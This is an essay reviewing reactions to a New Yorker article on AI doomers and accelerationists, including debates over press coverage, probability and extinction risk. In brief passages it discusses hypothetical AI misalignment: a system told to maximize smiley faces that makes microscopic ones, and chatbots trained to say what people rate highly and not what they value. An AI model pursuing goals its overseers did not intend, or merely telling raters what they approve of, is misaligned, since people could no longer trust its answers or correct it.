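The weak point in this argument is the claim that warnings of extinction are a distraction. Lennard notes that the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms. If so, years of talk about extinction had not stopped the public from noticing more immediate harms. The executives may well have hoped to change the subject, but there is little evidence that they succeeded. Schneier and Sanders, who side with the reformers on most things, thought that a civilization should be able to work on more than one problem at a time.

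The critics may be partly to blame. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology and has convinced itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore all at once.

The people who worry about present harms also disagree about what to do. Someone who designs a fairness metric usually hopes to improve a system, but Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call it "untenable" to recognize the harms of these systems while leaving room for their responsible use. If Marantz had added ethicists as a third camp, he would have had to obscure that disagreement too.

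### Two camps in one social scene

The contest between doomers and accelerationists describes the people Marantz set out to write about, a subculture based mostly around Berkeley, much better than it describes everyone who works on AI or argues about it. It is plainly a poor description of that wider group. The accelerationists are clearer about what they oppose than about what they want, and The New Atlantis counts effective altruism and AI safety among their chief adversaries. It would be hard to write about them without including the people they define themselves against, and a reporter who spends time in one community can reasonably describe the quarrel its members are having.

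That defense is weaker when the subject is broader. The question in the online version's standfirst is who will decide our fate, and the answer has to include many people who have never heard of either camp: legislators, generals, school boards, and the engineers who build dropout warnings. Turkel's letter is a fair objection to an article about that question, though it would be much less damaging if the article were about Berkeley.

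## How the people portrayed and other readers responded

Paul Crowley, a Londoner who now lives in the Santa Cruz mountains, is the only person known to be in the article who criticized it publicly. He complained in a post that it dealt too much with the people Marantz had interviewed and too little with their ideas. The only available account of the post is a short summary by Covarrubias, who says most of Crowley's concerns were of this kind. Covarrubias doesn't say which ideas Crowley wanted covered or what else bothered him.

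Crowley's comments on LessWrong suggest why he would care about the article, though they are not about it. In one, he says that people who know how to build AI are not experts on whether it is dangerous. Yudkowsky began by asking what would follow if somebody had a really effective AI, however they had built it. Crowley compares deferring to AI experts on this to thinking that only a nuclear physicist may have an opinion on the chance of a nuclear war over Kashmir. Someone who thinks this way will naturally want a magazine to print the argument and worry less about who makes it. But the comparison goes a bit too far, because whether a machine will have goals, and which ones, depends partly on how people train it, and engineers know something about that.

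Another of Crowley's comments makes the kind of argument that a profile tends to leave out. Yudkowsky once warned that an AI told to maximize smiley faces might make vast numbers of microscopic ones. A critic who posts as TurnTrout pointed out that a modern chatbot says no when asked whether this would be good. Crowley replied that the chatbot was trained to give answers that people rate highly, and people rate "no" highly, so Yudkowsky would have predicted the same answer. Crowley thinks the hard part is getting a machine to aim at what people value, which is more difficult to specify than what they will approve of. Crowley is right that the chatbot's answer doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but it doesn't support him either, since a chatbot that shared human values would also say no.

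The only other known responses from people and groups connected with the article are entries in lists of press coverage. Grace, in *Media*, and the Center for AI Safety each list it without comment. Grace's list also contains five of the misleading headlines about a 5% chance of human extinction, so she evidently lists coverage whether or not it describes her work accurately.

No leading effective accelerationist seems to have published a reply. None is known to appear in the article, so it isn't clear that any of them had a reason to respond.

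### A surprisingly good article

Covarrubias called the article "surprisingly good" and "honest, balanced, and even funny". He said that it took no position on AI safety but showed the field in a good light. His surprise makes more sense given the community's earlier dealings with the press.

In 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, began work on a story about Scott Alexander, who wrote the popular rationalist blog Slate Star Codex. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who knew the rationalists but wasn't quite one of them, spent many hours talking to Metz. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) found the finished story disjointed and thought its real thesis was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He agreed in a way, since people who learn to think for themselves will sometimes think bad things. *The Framers and the Framed*, a blog post about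 the dispute, lists nine writers who took the blogger's side against the newspaper, including Alexander himself. It also describes Gideon Lewis-Kraus's essay in The New Yorker as probably the best neutral account. So the magazine had earned some trust from people who followed the dispute, but rationalists had learned to expect trouble from reporters.

Michael Vassar responded with both relief and suspicion. He used to run the Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted Vassar's long reaction to Marantz's article in *AI #56: Blackwell That Ends Well*, a March 2024 issue of his newsletter. Vassar wrote that "for once we are not being straw-manned", and that Marantz had noticed more of the central points than he would expect from an article or even a book. He also found the tone "friendly but condescending", and thought Marantz kept raising important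 questions and then declining to take a position on them.

Many people who fear AI assume that executives and politicians will listen once they understand that they are in danger too. Vassar thought the article showed that the mainstream elite considers this hope naive. He suggested that executives may behave more like an aristocracy, with class loyalties stronger than their grip on reality. Mowshowitz, who shares most of the community's fears, agreed that a plan that depends on the powerful acting out of self-interest is a bad plan. In *AI #56* he treats the article as an example of what happens when someone tries to be sympathetic to rationalists, which is fainter praise than Covarrubias's.

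### Lasken's objection

Doug Lasken, who had no stake in the community's reputation, responded in September 2024. In *New Yorker article on AI debate*, he calls Marantz's article informative and interesting but thinks it has a bias, because it concentrates on what AI will do and neglects what people will do with it. He compares this to discussing how children develop without mentioning their parents.

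Lasken's main example is the atomic bomb. Most of the physicists who first studied the atom were not thinking of weapons, and Einstein said the idea had never occurred to him. Then rumors spread that Hitler's government was working on a bomb, and nearly all the major physicists supported building an American one. Lasken argues that human decisions, not the structure of the atom, caused the deaths that followed. He expects AI to become whatever its designers want, whether that is a medical system or a means of wiping out part of humanity.

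The first half of Lasken's argument is a sensible warning. Someone could use a perfectly obedient AI to do terrible things, and a reader who thinks only about rebellious machines may overlook that. But the second half assumes that AI will do what its designers want, and the people Marantz wrote about are frightened because they think it might not. AI can book appointments and, in some sense, pursue goals, while an atom can't. Lasken ends by proposing that people tell AI to sustain humanity and the Earth instead of asking whether it will, but alignment researchers don't know how to do that reliably.

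Lasken was thinking of deliberate destruction, possibly on a huge scale, while Dan Turkel, in a letter to the magazine, asked for more about the harms AI already causes. Both wanted more attention to human choices, whereas Crowley wanted more attention to an argument about machines. Marantz could hardly have satisfied all three in a magazine article.

### Testing Crowley's complaint

Unlike a summary of an argument, a profile can show how a few hundred people came to share an unusual fear, who trusts whom, and how they live with what they believe. These things matter if the same people advise governments and start companies. But a profile also risks leading readers to judge the belief by whether they like the people who hold it.

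When the people in a profile seem comfortable, their fear can look like a pose, even if the writer is sympathetic. Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, published a sympathetic profile of how "AI doomers" cope with their expectations, in which one of them advised readers to enjoy having hot showers. In *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism*, a blogger says that he struggled not to take the whole thing for parody. But the doomers' comfort doesn't show whether they are right about extinction.

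Lasken's post is weak evidence for Crowley's view. He learned the community's vocabulary and factions from Marantz's article and defined p(doom) correctly, but he then gave the arrival of AGI, an event, as a common answer to a question about probability. His objection also doesn't address the main reason to fear AI. The mistakes may be entirely his own, and one reader proves little. Vassar's reaction counts against Crowley's view, since he had known the arguments for years and thought Marantz had found most of the important ones. Perhaps the article includes the arguments in a form that only readers who already know them would recognize.

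### Davis's letter to Cade Metz

Zack M. Davis (2025) makes the best case for reporting ideas, though he was discussing Metz's work rather than Marantz's. By 2025 Metz was writing a book on the rationalists' influence over the people who built DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In correspondence published on LessWrong, Davis told Metz that he could not explain these people without explaining what had persuaded them.

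Metz had stressed the resemblance between religion and belief in the singularity, a future point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. Davis replied that the religious reading fits the promises of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who also wrote about the singularity, much better than it fits Yudkowsky's work. If religious appeal were the explanation, Davis argued, Kurzweil should have been the one to inspire a movement like this. Davis thinks Yudkowsky succeeded because his writings on reasoning seemed credible to people already fluent in science and technology.

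The test is clever, but Vassar offered a different explanation when he and Davis met Metz that October. He said that Kurzweil's predictions had come true and that Yudkowsky had become the bigger name without a similar record. He guessed that the market rewards apocalyptic warnings more than correct predictions. To decide between Davis's and Vassar's explanations, someone would have to ask early readers what had won them over, which is the sort of reporting Crowley complained about.

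Davis also wanted Metz to explain probability. Metz had said on a podcast in 2021 that because nobody knows the future, "we can make any claim we want." Davis replied that a forecast in numbers is much less free than that. Someone who gives ten events a 70% chance each should see about seven of them happen. He borrowed a parable from Yudkowsky about a journalist who has to explain why bond prices moved. Once the market has closed, the journalist can find a story for a rise or a fall. Beforehand, any extra confidence in a rise has to come out of the confidence in a fall:

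P(rise) + P(fall) + P(no change) = 1

Davis pointed out that newspaper readers understand weather forecasts and sports betting, so they could follow this method too. He is surely right, but the method is harder to test when he extends it to events that have never happened, such as an AI catastrophe. The probabilities must still add up to one, but nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past cases. A forecaster's good record on smaller questions about AI is some help, though it doesn't settle whether the same person can forecast extinction well.

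The letter's objection to one-sided skepticism is harder to answer. When Davis had earlier given reasons to expect very capable AI, Metz responded, "That's an argument", as though the other side had only facts. Davis replied that doubting a trend is also an argument, and that a forecaster who thinks progress could slow down should say how likely that is and defend the number. He added that his objection would stand even if the talk of imminent apocalypse proved to be bunk, because a person who looks for flaws in only one side's arguments will get worse at finding the truth.

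He also reminded Metz that people in the community disagree with one another. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects today's language models to level off before systems more like the human brain overtake them. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote in 2019 that people had an incentive to invent reasons for expecting AGI soon because it made their projects look important. Neither fits the usual picture of a doomer, and a reporter who treats the group as a personality type could easily miss them.

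Davis accepted that Metz had a legitimate story about technology workers with a shared ideology, and said he expected neither a puff piece nor agreement. He wanted readers to learn that these people mean their claims literally and put AI in the same class as global warming or an asteroid strike. Metz replied the next day that Davis had explained his position well. Metz said he wanted to explain it to others, but that other positions deserved a place too.

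The October conversation got closer to what divides them. Davis objected that Metz often said "I get it" when he plainly hadn't. Metz answered that he meant he understood Davis's stance. For a reporter that may be enough, since the job is to describe accurately what somebody believes. Davis wanted Metz to follow the reasoning and say where it failed, if it did. (Vassar had meanwhile started dictating the conversation to Google's chatbot Gemini in the hope that it would help them understand one another, which may not be the quickest way to win over a reporter.)

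Vassar accused Marantz of condescension out of the same frustration. Readers who believe that everyone might die want to know whether a writer thinks their view is true, not that he finds it interesting.

### Nirit Weiss-Blatt's opposite complaint

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about how the press covers technology, thinks these ideas already get far too much room. In April 2023, in *The AI Dilemma’s Panic-as-a-Business* (Weiss-Blatt, 2023), she accused the makers of a popular presentation on AI of frightening people with dubious survey statistics and distracting them from real issues. She thinks the worst doomers are those whose product is the panic itself. In *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, which she wrote for Techdirt that same month, she says that Altman at least uses apocalyptic talk to sell actual products.

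In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she advises journalists to write much more about the people involved, whereas Crowley wanted less. Whenever a story raises the fear of uncontrollable AI, she wants the reporter to ask who is giving the warning, what way of thinking shaped it, and who pays for their work. She complains that reporters seldom mention the rationalists and effective altruists behind the warnings, or their biggest funders, whom she names as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars through a cryptocurrency donation in 2021, and she thinks reporters should say so when it lobbies for strict rules.

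Her evidence that alarming stories attract readers is decent. A Guardian journalist reported that the paper's piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its piece on best-case ones. An analysis of British headlines from early 2023 found that only 13% were about positive uses. The other 87% weren't necessarily about extinction, since they could include headlines about problems such as students cheating with ChatGPT.

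Marantz's article partly does what she asks, because it is about the subculture behind the warnings. Published accounts don't say whether he traced the money. Her questions are useful for any reporter, and a reader who can't judge a technical argument has good reason to want the answers. But she also writes that the validity of the doomers' claims "hardly matters" at this point because what counts is keeping up a collective storyline. The validity of those claims matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to regulate AI, and they can't judge whether a warning is correct by knowing who paid for it.

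Weiss-Blatt returned to the subject in April 2026 with *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a review of the film *The AI Doc*. She objects that the filmmakers put the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she describes as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Crowley would say that neither person's credentials settle the question. Credentials don't clearly favor Weiss-Blatt's side anyway, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have better ones than almost anybody in the field, both signed the statement on extinction risk.
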